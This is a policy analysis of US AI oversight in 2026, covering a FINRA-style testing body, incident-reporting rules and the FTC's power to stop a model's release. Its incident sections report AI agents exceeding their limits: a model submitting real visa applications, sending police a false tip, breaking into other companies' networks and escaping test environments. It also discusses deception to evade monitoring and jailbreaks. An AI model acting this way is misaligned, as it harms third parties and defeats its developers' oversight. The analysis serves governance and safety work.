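Nguyen and his co-authors favour a body of this kind but think its design will decide whether it works. Their main worry about money comes from the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after issuers had paid for the ratings of their own securities. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by giving public governors a majority on its board, although these governors' own interests can change over time. The authors propose to go further by separating three jobs:

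- **Defining "safe" and "tested".** No money from AI companies would pay for this work.
- **Building shared testing tools.** The industry would pay for them, so that different evaluators could produce comparable results.
- **Testing the models.** Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do this. The authors suggest pairing the research organisation RAND, for its experience with classified work, with a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

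They also want companies to commit money and access together for several years, and to open models they use internally but have not released. Hassabis's plan is weak on this last point because the intrusions at Hugging Face and elsewhere happened during training or testing, so a review that began 30 days before release could have come too late to prevent them.

Two other problems have no close parallel at FINRA. First, a test may reveal a capability so dangerous that the result itself must be secret, and a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for foreign spies. Nguyen and colleagues would have a small group with security clearances pass on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests. Second, the science of testing is unsettled, and a certificate for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. They would therefore have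 the body certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring. This fits the Accord, in which auditors examine a company's controls.

Kupor's main objection to legislation, as he told Curi, is that the worst course would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build regulation on it. This is a fair criticism of a statute that lists particular tests, but it is less of an obstacle to such a body. Congress authorised self-regulatory associations of securities dealers in 1938, and they have since changed their rules many times under the SEC's supervision. A law on AI could likewise fix who must join, who may inspect and who hears appeals, and leave the technical standards to the body.

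### Law enforcement and the Justice Department

Ferguson's committee deals with "law enforcement and responsibility". Since Clayton expects either the FTC or the Justice Department to act against any wrongdoing, the committee has to coordinate the two agencies. Both enforce antitrust law, but the FTC brings civil cases and only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes.

An intrusion by an AI agent shows why the agencies need to agree on their roles. The main federal law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can apply it to a criminal who tells a model to break into a bank. But if an agent breaks in while trying to complete an ordinary test, prosecutors may be unable to show that any person intended it, even if the developer was careless. A civil case might then work better, if the FTC's powers cover that kind of carelessness.

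Ferguson does not control federal prosecutors, and nobody from the Justice Department was on the published list of members. The committee can still prevent the two agencies from giving a company conflicting instructions. It could also ask them which of the companies' safety discussions under the Accord they consider lawful.

### Kupor's committee and the question of jobs

Kupor's committee is to coordinate with private companies on critical infrastructure. Before the meeting, he told Curi that he would start by seeking the views of the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. Operators in these industries can tell him how long they need to repair a system and what help they lack. This information is also needed for the PCAST study.

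The Treasury and CISA were already doing related work. Kupor is not involved in the rivalry between Bessent and Cairncross, so he may be a useful go-between. But a power company could now receive requests from three parts of the government, and the people best able to help it repair its systems work at CISA, not for Kupor.

Kupor is also an unexpected choice because he manages the federal workforce. Nguyen and colleagues regard skilled testers as the scarcest resource in AI oversight, and recommend offering stable careers, as well as scholarships in exchange for public service. Kupor already runs Tech Force and could expand it along those lines, but none of the Super Intelligence Force's published tasks concerns recruitment.

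The Force left the effects of AI on employment largely outside its main work. Clayton said that workforce and economic effects would "be reported to the Department of Labor". The department collects much of the country's employment data, so it can measure job losses better than the Force could, but it has no committee in the Force and no published role in the February report. PCAST's official mandate includes advice on what new technologies mean for American workers, according to IQ Wiki, but the three areas assigned to it do not include that subject.

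The final report may leave the division of labour much as it is. Kupor told Curi that one possible outcome was to split AI regulation among different federal agencies. People who understand banks would then oversee how banks use AI. But the same frontier model may serve a bank, a hospital and a power plant, and none of their regulators would be responsible for how its developer trained it.

### Nguyen's priorities and the Force's agenda

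Nguyen published his advice to the Force in a Council on Foreign Relations article on 7 October, eight days before the Force met. He argued that self-regulation could work if the industry cooperated with the government and other groups affected by AI, and he wanted the United States to lead in identifying new security threats and safety risks. The PCAST study serves the latter aim, and the working group on the Accord could become the government's side of the cooperation he recommended.

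The agenda deals much less with who should take part. Kupor's consultations will include some of the industries that Nguyen wanted represented in the self-regulatory body. The Force assigned no one to consult public interest groups, although Trump had told it to do so. None of the assignments of 15 October involves allies, although in their July article Nguyen and his co-authors had also recommended seats for allied governments. They argued that Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would be reluctant to accept standards from a body that American companies paid for.

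*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) lists the security of open-weight models as another of Nguyen's priorities. Once users have downloaded a model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves, its developer can't recall them or reliably stop anyone from removing the model's safeguards. This is a serious gap in any plan based on FINRA, because expelling a developer doesn't affect copies already in circulation, and a Chinese developer may never have been a member. PCAST can take up this problem under cybersecurity or dual use, but the Force did not give it a committee of its own or a separate place in the study.

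Daws also lists US-China dialogue among Nguyen's priorities. The two countries could, for instance, agree to warn each other when an AI agent escapes its developer's control and enters networks abroad. They could do this without sharing technology or slowing AI development. Two weeks before the meeting, Trump had ruled out working with Xi on AI governance, and the Force assigned no work on the subject.

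## Early-warning protocols between AI companies and the government

At the first meeting, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed to design a way for American developers to warn the U.S. government when something goes wrong. The Force had already demanded such warnings but had no procedure for receiving them.

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had filed 20 visa applications through the department's public website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic had given the model a practice copy of the form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it instead. The department processed none of the applications. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

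The Force's leaders responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The leaders named no penalty for a company that did not disclose an incident. Michael does not appear to have published a protocol by early December.

### What officials have said about the protocol

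Stan lists the events that the protocol is meant to cover. Most of the other known terms come from the Force's October statement.

| Element | What officials have said | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues | How serious an event must be; whether close calls and dangerous test results count |
| Deadline | "Immediately" | When the clock starts; what the first report must contain |
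| Recipient | The government | Which office takes the call and whom it alerts |
| Confidentiality | Full openness towards victims and the public | Which details may stay secret, and who may read them |
| Legal force | "Not optional" | Any law, penalty or enforcing agency |

In the statement, the Force's leaders referred to a "memorandum of understanding" that Trump had secured with the frontier developers. The Accord, if that is what they meant, contains no promise to notify the government. Officials have not cited a law that supports the demand, but Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. In June, he had argued that companies were responsible for protecting their models against exploitation (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies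 have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*).

The day after the Force met, NIST, NSA and CISA published the closest thing to a draft early-warning protocol, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, the ninth of which is "Notify Government". On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the sharing of incident information, and the division of responsibilities between developers and users, as future work.

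### What counts as an incident

If a thief copies a model's weights, that is an ordinary cyber incident, because it compromises the developer's information. The FBI, which Horizon describes as the lead agency for investigating intrusions, can help by looking for the thief, and the intelligence agencies can help by looking for the copy abroad.

An agent that acts outside its limits is harder to classify. NIST, the NSA and CISA use the term "control incident" for a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromises its operator's limits or means of oversight. The action counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was, because the first term refers to the source, an AI system, and the second to the target, a computer system or its information. The visa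 applications were only a control incident, since the model didn't break into anything.

The agencies' definition excludes an agent that obeys hidden commands planted by an attacker, for instance on a web page. That makes sense for research into why agents misbehave on their own, but less sense for an early warning, because a hospital with a stranger's agent in its network needs to be warned whether or not an attacker is directing the agent. The Force's list is wider and includes jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safeguards. People jailbreak models so often that Michael would need a threshold for reporting them. He would also need to reassure developers, who will remember that a suspected jailbreak led to the export controls on Anthropic in June.

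A dangerous capability found in testing fits none of these categories. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can plan a working attack on a power grid. Nobody has stolen the model, and it has stayed within its limits. The discovery is also not a "near-miss", which the agencies define as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. Yet a warning about it may be the most useful kind, because grid operators could repair their systems before the model's release. Developers can give such warnings voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did that autumn about weaknesses they had found in cryptography.

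### Who judges severity

The three agencies advise each developer to write its own severity criteria and leave a common scale for later. A developer knows its systems best, but it also has an interest in rating its own failures as minor. Officials could not grade the incidents themselves, because companies were already examining tens of thousands of them in September.

Michael could avoid much of this problem by choosing triggers that require little judgement, such as an agent entering someone else's computer system or a copy of the weights leaving the company. Severity would then determine who responds and how quickly, but a company could not avoid reporting an intrusion by calling it trivial.

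Investigators from outside the company could make the harder judgements later. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September paper from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses. It also recommends specifying which data developers must preserve. Without that rule, before an investigation began, a company could delete the records of what its agent did.

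### Reporting on incomplete facts

Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that a report's purpose should determine its deadline and contents. If officials want to contain an agent that is still loose, they need a call within hours, but it only has to cover what the agent has entered, how it got in, and whether it is still running. If they want to learn why the agent misbehaved, they need its full records and can wait weeks for them, so a single report cannot serve both purposes well.

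*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the government about the Australian intrusion after discovering it, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A two-stage report, with preliminary findings first and a full account later, would have helped reduce the delay, and an emergency phone number would have given the company a better channel than the inbox.

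Even a very short reporting deadline does little if the company has not noticed the problem. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. A one-hour deadline starting at discovery would have removed a week or two from a delay of more than two months. The protocol therefore also has to address how closely developers monitor their agents. NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend such monitoring, but developers can ignore the advice.

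### What the government can do with a warning

The best argument for telling the government as well as the victim is that CISA can warn other organisations with the same weakness. An agent that got into one company through a flaw in common software could get into thousands of others, and the AI developer may not know which ones. The FBI can also collect evidence, and the NSA can help work out what the agent did.

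Stopping the agent is usually the developer's job, since it runs on the developer's computers. But if the agent has copied itself elsewhere, officials might have to persuade several cloud companies, some of them abroad, to shut down machines within hours. A protocol would need to list whom to call at those companies. To reduce the risk of such copying, the three agencies recommend restricting any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights.

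### Reporting laws in force and pending

Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires developers to report that their models have broken out. Several other regimes cover some of these incidents, and the federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will do so too once its rules take effect. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November.

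| Law | What must be reported | First report due | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" at frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public safety authority in the 24-hour cases | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours | New York State | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
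| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | EU AI Office | In force |
| CIRCIA | Substantial cyber incidents at critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Awaiting final rule |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with a 72-hour deadline from the start of 2027. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois matter less than they seem to because the definition of an incident is narrow. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. GovAI notes that California officials concluded the Hugging Face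 attack fell below the threshold. Fischer and Presta know of no breakout that has clearly met it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for companies that sign it. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. The AI Act, the law behind the code, may not cover breaches. Its definition of a serious incident arguably leaves out the Hugging Face attack, and the European Commission's guidance that breaches count is not binding. OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. The Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

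CIRCIA has the opposite weakness. It covers intrusions that cause no physical harm, but only the organisation that was attacked has to report them. If the rule covered an AI developer, the developer would have to report the theft of its own model but not what its model had done to others.

Michael's work could also affect the state laws. SB 53 lets California accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal protocol specific and strict enough to qualify could give developers one procedure to follow without the court battles that the administration has been preparing against the states.

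### One incident, hour by hour

Suppose that in January 2027 an American developer is training an agent on programming tasks, and the agent leaves its test environment and enters the network of a company that runs appointment systems for hospitals in California and Belgium. Suppose also that the developer has signed the EU code and is subject to the American state laws, and that CIRCIA's rule is in effect and covers the appointments company.

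At hour 0, a monitor flags the traffic and the developer's staff stop the agent. The Force expects developers to report the incident immediately, but has not told them which office to call. The EU code's five-day reporting period for a serious breach begins, because the developer now knows that its model was involved. Neither California nor New York requires a report, because nobody is hurt.

**Hour 6.** According to the developer's records, the agent spent nine days in the network and copied staff passwords. The developer phones the appointments company, which now has good reason to believe it has suffered a reportable incident. The company's own 72 hours start now, so its report to CISA is due at hour 78. It doesn't have to know the cause by then, according to a National Law Review summary of the rule. If the developer hadn't told the company, the 72 hours wouldn't have started until the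 company noticed something wrong.

At hour 30, the appointment system crashes because of the agent's changes, and hospitals postpone treatments. The EU code's two-day limit does not apply, because engineers can repair the damage. Read literally, California's 24-hour rule does not apply either, even though patients are in danger, because it covers only events that are already critical safety incidents and nobody has been injured yet.

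**At hour 60**, the system is working again, but the developer learns that a postponed treatment has left a patient in California seriously ill. If this counts as bodily injury caused by the loss of control, New York's report is due at hour 132 and California's at hour 420, fifteen days after the discovery. The EU code's deadline for reporting the breach is hour 120.

The developer's first fixed deadline is therefore in Brussels, five days after discovery. Its first American deadline comes half a day later and applies only because someone fell ill. A federal protocol would help most in the first few hours, when CISA could still warn other companies with the same flaw and the appointments company could change its passwords and look for damage.

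### Too many reports

American companies already face many overlapping reporting rules. Healey cites a government count showing that 22 federal agencies require cyber-incident reports and only three accept another agency's form. Many of the comments on CIRCIA's proposed rule asked for a narrower scope and less work. Too many reports of trivial incidents would also make the dangerous incidents harder to spot.

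GovAI wants mandatory reporting regimes to include near-misses because they reveal recurring weaknesses before anyone is hurt. Michael could ask companies to call immediately about a short list of events and to summarize the rest periodically, including near-misses. The calls could use CISA's reporting form, which the agency revised on 9 November to help connect related attacks. CISA would probably have to add questions about AI agents that act without instructions, since the form sorts incidents into malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats.

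### Secrecy

The Force told Anthropic in October that it expected full transparency towards the public. But a complete report may describe a flaw that other organisations have not yet fixed, so companies will reasonably want to keep such details confidential. Existing programmes offer models for this. CISA can protect information that companies submit voluntarily, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law while requiring anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

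Companies could also use secrecy to hide embarrassing news. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. A protocol run by security officials could make such delays easier to defend, because a company could say that it had told the government. Michael could guard against this by setting a deadline for each company to publish a summary, with extensions only while a flaw remains unfixed.

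### Liability

A candid report explains what failed and what the company's engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove. Companies that fear being sued or prosecuted will investigate less thoroughly and write less down. At a meeting in mid-November, the Force urged agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Emergent is a software company and its account relies on an unnamed official, so the details are uncertain. If it is right, the Force moved from threats to incentives in about five weeks.

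Federal agencies can promise not to use a report against a company, but they cannot stop a state attorney general, the EU or a hospital's lawyers from doing so. Congress can offer broader protection, as it did in CIRCIA, which keeps reports out of court and stops regulators from basing enforcement on them alone. To avoid rewarding carelessness, the usual worry about such protection, the law can protect only the report and leave investigators free to prove the same failure from other evidence. American aviation has long worked on a similar principle. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations.

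### Reporting to the Pentagon

Developers have particular reasons not to report their failures to the Pentagon. It buys their models, so a company that reports honestly could lose a contract. The Pentagon had also been in open conflict with Anthropic earlier that year. Michael's threat of export controls makes it even harder to treat him as a neutral recipient of such reports.

His defenders can point to the NSA's technical skill and to precedent. Defence contractors already have to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, as Mondaq's *The shifting nature of cyber incident regulatory reporting obligations* explains. But those contractors are protecting the Pentagon's own information. If a developer's agent enters a hospital's systems, the incident is a civilian one, and the developer may hold patients' records that the military has no reason to see.

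CISA is the more natural recipient, since it will receive CIRCIA reports and already works with infrastructure operators, though it is short-staffed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cited in War on the Rocks, has proposed another option, a single federal "fusion point" for information about AI risks. Either could receive the first report and pass technical details to the NSA when necessary. Michael can still arrange this, because the Force asked him to design the system and no official has publicly said that the Pentagon must receive the reports.

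## Whether the FTC can stop an AI model before release

A developer can warn the government that its new model is dangerous and still release it. The Accord does not forbid this, and testing under the June order is voluntary. In autumn 2026 the administration maintained that it could deal with unsafe AI under existing laws. The FTC is central to that position because it can ask a judge to stop a company before anyone is harmed. But the FTC would have to apply consumer protection law to a dangerous model, and its chairman has argued against one of the legal theories it would need.

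### What officials claimed

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said on Fox News on Sunday 20 September that the government had enough tools for such problems and had used them before, according to a Chinese summary of the interview, 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026). He added that companies worried about their own technology could stop without anyone forcing them. In the reported remarks, he did not name the FTC or describe a power to block a release. The tool the government had used most visibly was the Commerce Department's export controls.

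Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, made a narrower claim. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he warned AI companies that the people who operate "rogue" AI, rather than the tools themselves, would be held responsible. He did not say whether the FTC could keep a model off the market. Clayton was no more specific in October. He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, but releasing a powerful model is not wrongdoing in itself.

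Ferguson had also opened an investigation into whether OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had broken the FTC Act. An FTC spokesperson confirmed it on 30 September, as Constantin (2026) reported in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*. FTC staff were drafting civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas and can force executives to testify. An official told the New York Post that Ferguson had started the investigation before the Hugging Face attack became known, so the attack cannot have prompted it. Four days after the FTC's confirmation, Trump made Ferguson a vice chair of the Force. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, pointed out that Ferguson was now investigating two of the companies the Force was supposed to coordinate with.

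The debate in the spring gives some reason to doubt that officials thought they could already block models. Kevin Hassett wanted an order under which developers would release models "after they've been proven safe", MeriTalk reported. Other officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them, Axios reported in May. If existing law had clearly let the government stop a release, they would have had less to argue about. Hassett compared AI models with medicines, but a drug company must prove to the Food and Drug Administration that its product is safe and effective before selling it. An AI developer needs no approval, so the FTC would have to prove its case against the release.

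### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 bans unfair methods of competition as well as "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", but the competition ban protects rivalry between companies and has little to do with a model's safety.

A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions, which the FTC set out in 1983:

- The company makes a claim, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
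- It is likely to mislead consumers who are behaving reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It also presumes that claims about safety are material.

Unfairness does not require a false statement. Congress wrote a three-part test into the law in 1994:

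- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The test is strict because the FTC once used the word "unfair" more broadly. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertisements for sugary food during children's programmes. The Washington Post mocked the agency as a "national nanny", and Congress curbed its powers, according to Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026). The FTC wrote the three-part test in 1980 to reassure Congress. A court would therefore be wary of an argument that a release is unfair just because it is reckless or officials dislike the product.

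### Section 13(b) and the judge's decision

The FTC usually enforces Section 5 through its own administrative proceedings, which can take more than a year. Section 13(b) offers a faster way by letting the commissioners go straight to a federal court if they have reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" a law the FTC enforces.

The judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days and a preliminary injunction after a fuller hearing. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win and compares the harm an injunction would prevent with the harm it would do. Most courts give the public's interest more weight than the company's and do not require the FTC to prove irreparable harm, as a private plaintiff normally must. If the FTC intends to decide the case in its own proceedings, it must file its complaint there within 20 days or the injunction lapses. It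 can instead ask the court for a permanent injunction.

The words "about to violate" matter most before a release. In 2019 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia threw out an FTC case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma, whose alleged misconduct had ended years earlier. The court held that the FTC must point to a violation that is under way or impending, not just a past one. Some other courts have accepted a showing that the conduct is likely to recur. Under the stricter standard, OpenAI's intrusions in the summer would not by themselves justify an order against its next model, although the FTC could use them as evidence of what that model was likely to do.

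The Supreme Court narrowed Section 13(b) in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case in which a lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices ruled unanimously that Section 13(b) does not let courts order companies to give money back, because it is meant to stop conduct rather than remedy past harm. The ruling took away much of the FTC's bargaining strength, since a company may fear a large repayment more than an injunction. But the FTC can still seek injunctions, which it would need to halt a release.

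The FTC already uses Section 13(b) to stop mergers before they happen. But the parties to a large merger must notify the government and then wait, usually 30 days, while officials examine the deal. AI developers don't have to give notice or wait before releasing a model. The early access in the June order is mainly for the security agencies and the Treasury, so the FTC might learn of a new model on the same day as customers. If the developer publishes the weights, an injunction cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

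### A release despite failed tests

Suppose a company that signed the Accord plans to release a model in two weeks. Its internal team and its outside evaluator have both found that the model sometimes breaks into other computer systems when it cannot finish a task, and that users can easily get past its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. The board has received both reports, but the chief executive wants to go ahead. An employee tells the FTC.

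The FTC's lawyers would first demand the test results. The power to do so is useful even without a lawsuit, because the Accord lets companies keep their auditors' findings private. But the company could challenge the demand in court, and two weeks is little time to litigate that. If the FTC obtained the reports, the commissioners would vote on whether to sue, and the lawyers would allege deception, unfairness, or both.

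#### The case for deception

The FTC can hold a company to a promise it made voluntarily. It has brought cases against Snapchat for saying that messages disappeared when recipients could save them, and against Zoom for overstating its encryption. By the same reasoning, the FTC can bring a case over a pledge made at the White House if it misleads consumers. The FTC could already have made this argument in 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made safety pledges to President Biden.

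The developer in the example has promised controls to ensure that its models do not enter other systems "in unintended ways". The FTC would argue that releasing a model known to enter systems in this way makes the promise false. It could add that ordinary people understood the Accord as an assurance about the products they use. For example, Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reported that the Accord included internal and external reviews of the technology. A reasonable reader might assume that a company would not ignore the results.

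The company would point out that it tested the model, had someone outside check the controls, and reported to the board, as it had promised. The Accord does not prohibit releasing a model that fails, and the company can say that it is fixing the problems. It would also deny that anyone chose its chatbot because of the one-page Accord.

Even if the FTC won a deception case, its order might not stop the release. The natural remedy for deception is to make the company correct what it says. The company could publish the failed tests, stop calling the model safe and release it on schedule. Customers would know the risk, but a hospital whose network the model later entered would be no better protected. The deception case is much stronger if the company has specifically told customers that the model passed its tests, but such a claim is also easier to correct.

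#### The case for unfairness

The FTC's authority over unfair practices fits the danger better than its authority over deceptive ones, because disclosing the danger does not remove it. A patient cannot avoid an attack on a hospital's computers by reading a warning on a developer's website. The FTC can also count injuries to people who never bought the product. In 2010 a federal appeals court in California upheld the FTC's case against the company behind Qchex, a website that let users create and send cheques without properly checking who owned the bank accounts. Fraudsters had used the site to write cheques on other people's accounts, and the court held the company responsible because its service had produced the cheques.

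The FTC's main difficulty would be proving likely injury. In 2017 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed the agency's unfairness claim against D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras with alleged security flaws, because the agency had not identified anyone whose sensitive information had been exposed. Here the FTC could point to the summer's intrusions and the company's own tests, so its case would be stronger than the one against D-Link. It would still have to show that what happened in a test environment was likely to happen to real people after release, despite any safeguards the company had added.

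Weighing the benefits is at least as hard. The same model may write code, do scientific work and help a hospital find flaws in its software. The company would ask the judge to count these benefits, and it could quote Trump's warning that delay would help China. If the failed tests mainly concerned misuse by customers, the company could also quote Ferguson.

In 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, opposed a case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In a dissent quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, he wrote that treating such a tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud" went against precedent and common sense. Ferguson could distinguish the model from Rytr's tool by pointing to the model's own break-ins, which don't require a dishonest customer. That would fit his September warning that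 people must answer for rogue AI. But the FTC would still have a weak argument against a model that is dangerous mainly because criminals could use it.

If the FTC won, it would have to specify exactly what the order forbids. A federal appeals court in Atlanta set aside an FTC order against the medical laboratory LabMD in 2018 because it told the company to maintain reasonable data security without specifying what that required. An order not to release a model until it is safe would have the same defect, so the FTC would need to name a test and a passing score. The government finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it, which would leave the judge with no public federal standard to adopt.

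The developer might also argue that blocking a model violates the First Amendment, particularly if it planned to publish the weights. American courts are very reluctant to forbid publication in advance, but they have not settled how far that protection covers AI models. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

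In the example, the FTC would have a reasonable chance of winning a short delay, because the company's own evaluators had found the danger and the harm would fall on strangers. A long ban would be much harder to win. The FTC would have had less evidence if the company had run few tests and kept poor records, so current law gives a careless developer some advantage over a careful one.

### Florida's request for an injunction

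A similar dispute had already reached a state court. In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). His motion used OpenAI's own safety warnings as evidence, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* (Downing, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models.

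Uthmeier's request goes further than the example because it covers development as well as release. An order that blocked only the public release would not have protected Hugging Face. But a judge would probably find it harder to supervise research inside a company than the sale of a product. OpenAI's pause weakens the argument that harm is imminent.

State consumer protection laws are mostly modelled on Section 5, so a ruling under one of them would help predict how a federal judge might view an FTC case.

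### The FTC's record on AI

The FTC's recent AI cases are mostly about exaggerated advertising, and the following examples all concerned products already on sale. In April 2025 it acted against Workado, which had claimed its software could identify AI-written text with 98 per cent accuracy. The FTC put the figure for ordinary text at 53 per cent. That August it sued Air AI over claims about what customers could earn with its sales software. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they tested companion chatbots for harm to children.

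Some older settlements show that the FTC can obtain orders against a technology itself as well as against its advertising. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to stop using facial recognition for five years after its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC had also made several companies delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. But in those cases the companies consented, and the alleged harm had already happened.

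Under Ferguson, the agency moved away from such remedies. On 22 December 2025 it cancelled the Rytr order, its first action under the AI Action Plan's instruction to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation" (Mintz, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Consent Order in Shift Toward Federal AI Policy*, 2026). A developer facing an injunction would surely ask why the FTC was imposing a heavier burden than the one it had lifted from Rytr.

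In July 2026 the FTC proposed the policy statement on state AI laws that Trump had requested, which warns companies that "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with such laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The statement is based on the FTC's view that AI companies have told consumers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim to give users what they asked for, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains.

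Ferguson could adapt this theory to safety. If selling a chatbot implies that the chatbot is designed to be accurate, selling an AI agent may imply that the agent will not break into a stranger's network to finish a task. Consumers are more likely to expect this than ideological neutrality, but the FTC has not made it part of the proposal.

In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), Tori Noble and Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the agency to withdraw the statement, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Their objection concerns official judgements about a model's answers, so it applies less to a case about break-ins. Still, if the agency stretches the idea of deception for political purposes, judges may be less willing to trust it when the danger is physical.

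### Staff and expertise

The FTC is a law enforcement agency with a small technical staff. Ferguson told Congress in May 2025 that he expected to cut its workforce from about 1,300 people to about 1,100. Those employees must also police mergers, fraud and privacy. An office of technologists, founded in 2023, advises the agency's lawyers. The technologists could read a company's test reports, but repeating the tests on a frontier model takes specialised skills, a lot of computing power and access to the model.

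The FTC would most naturally turn for help to the government's AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, but by November the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The FTC could hire private experts instead, but one of the best-known groups, the nonprofit METR, is among the organisations the FTC planned to demand information from.

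The FTC's lack of expertise matters less if it sticks to contradictions in a company's own documents. Lawyers can compare a public claim that a model passed its tests with an internal report that it failed. That is another reason to expect a deception case before an unfairness case, even though deception offers a weaker remedy.

### The president's control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress created the FTC in 1914 as a commission whose members a president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without citing any of those grounds. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued, and the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case.

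The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened the president's control over the FTC. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, writes of "the remaking of an independent commission" and notes that the FTC issued its AI policy statement within days of the decision. The statement closely followed Trump's agenda. In it, the FTC asserted that Section 5 could override some state AI laws, but acknowledged that the FTC Act has no express provision for this.

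Trump had already been giving the FTC instructions for some time. Commenting on his December 2025 order, IAPP observed that presidents had historically avoided dictating policy outcomes to the agency. The decision to sue an AI company over a release would therefore in practice be Trump's as much as Ferguson's. If Trump wanted to stop a model, he could have the case filed quickly, and the Force gives Clayton a direct way to ask for it. Trump could also prevent the case if he thought the release would help America stay ahead.

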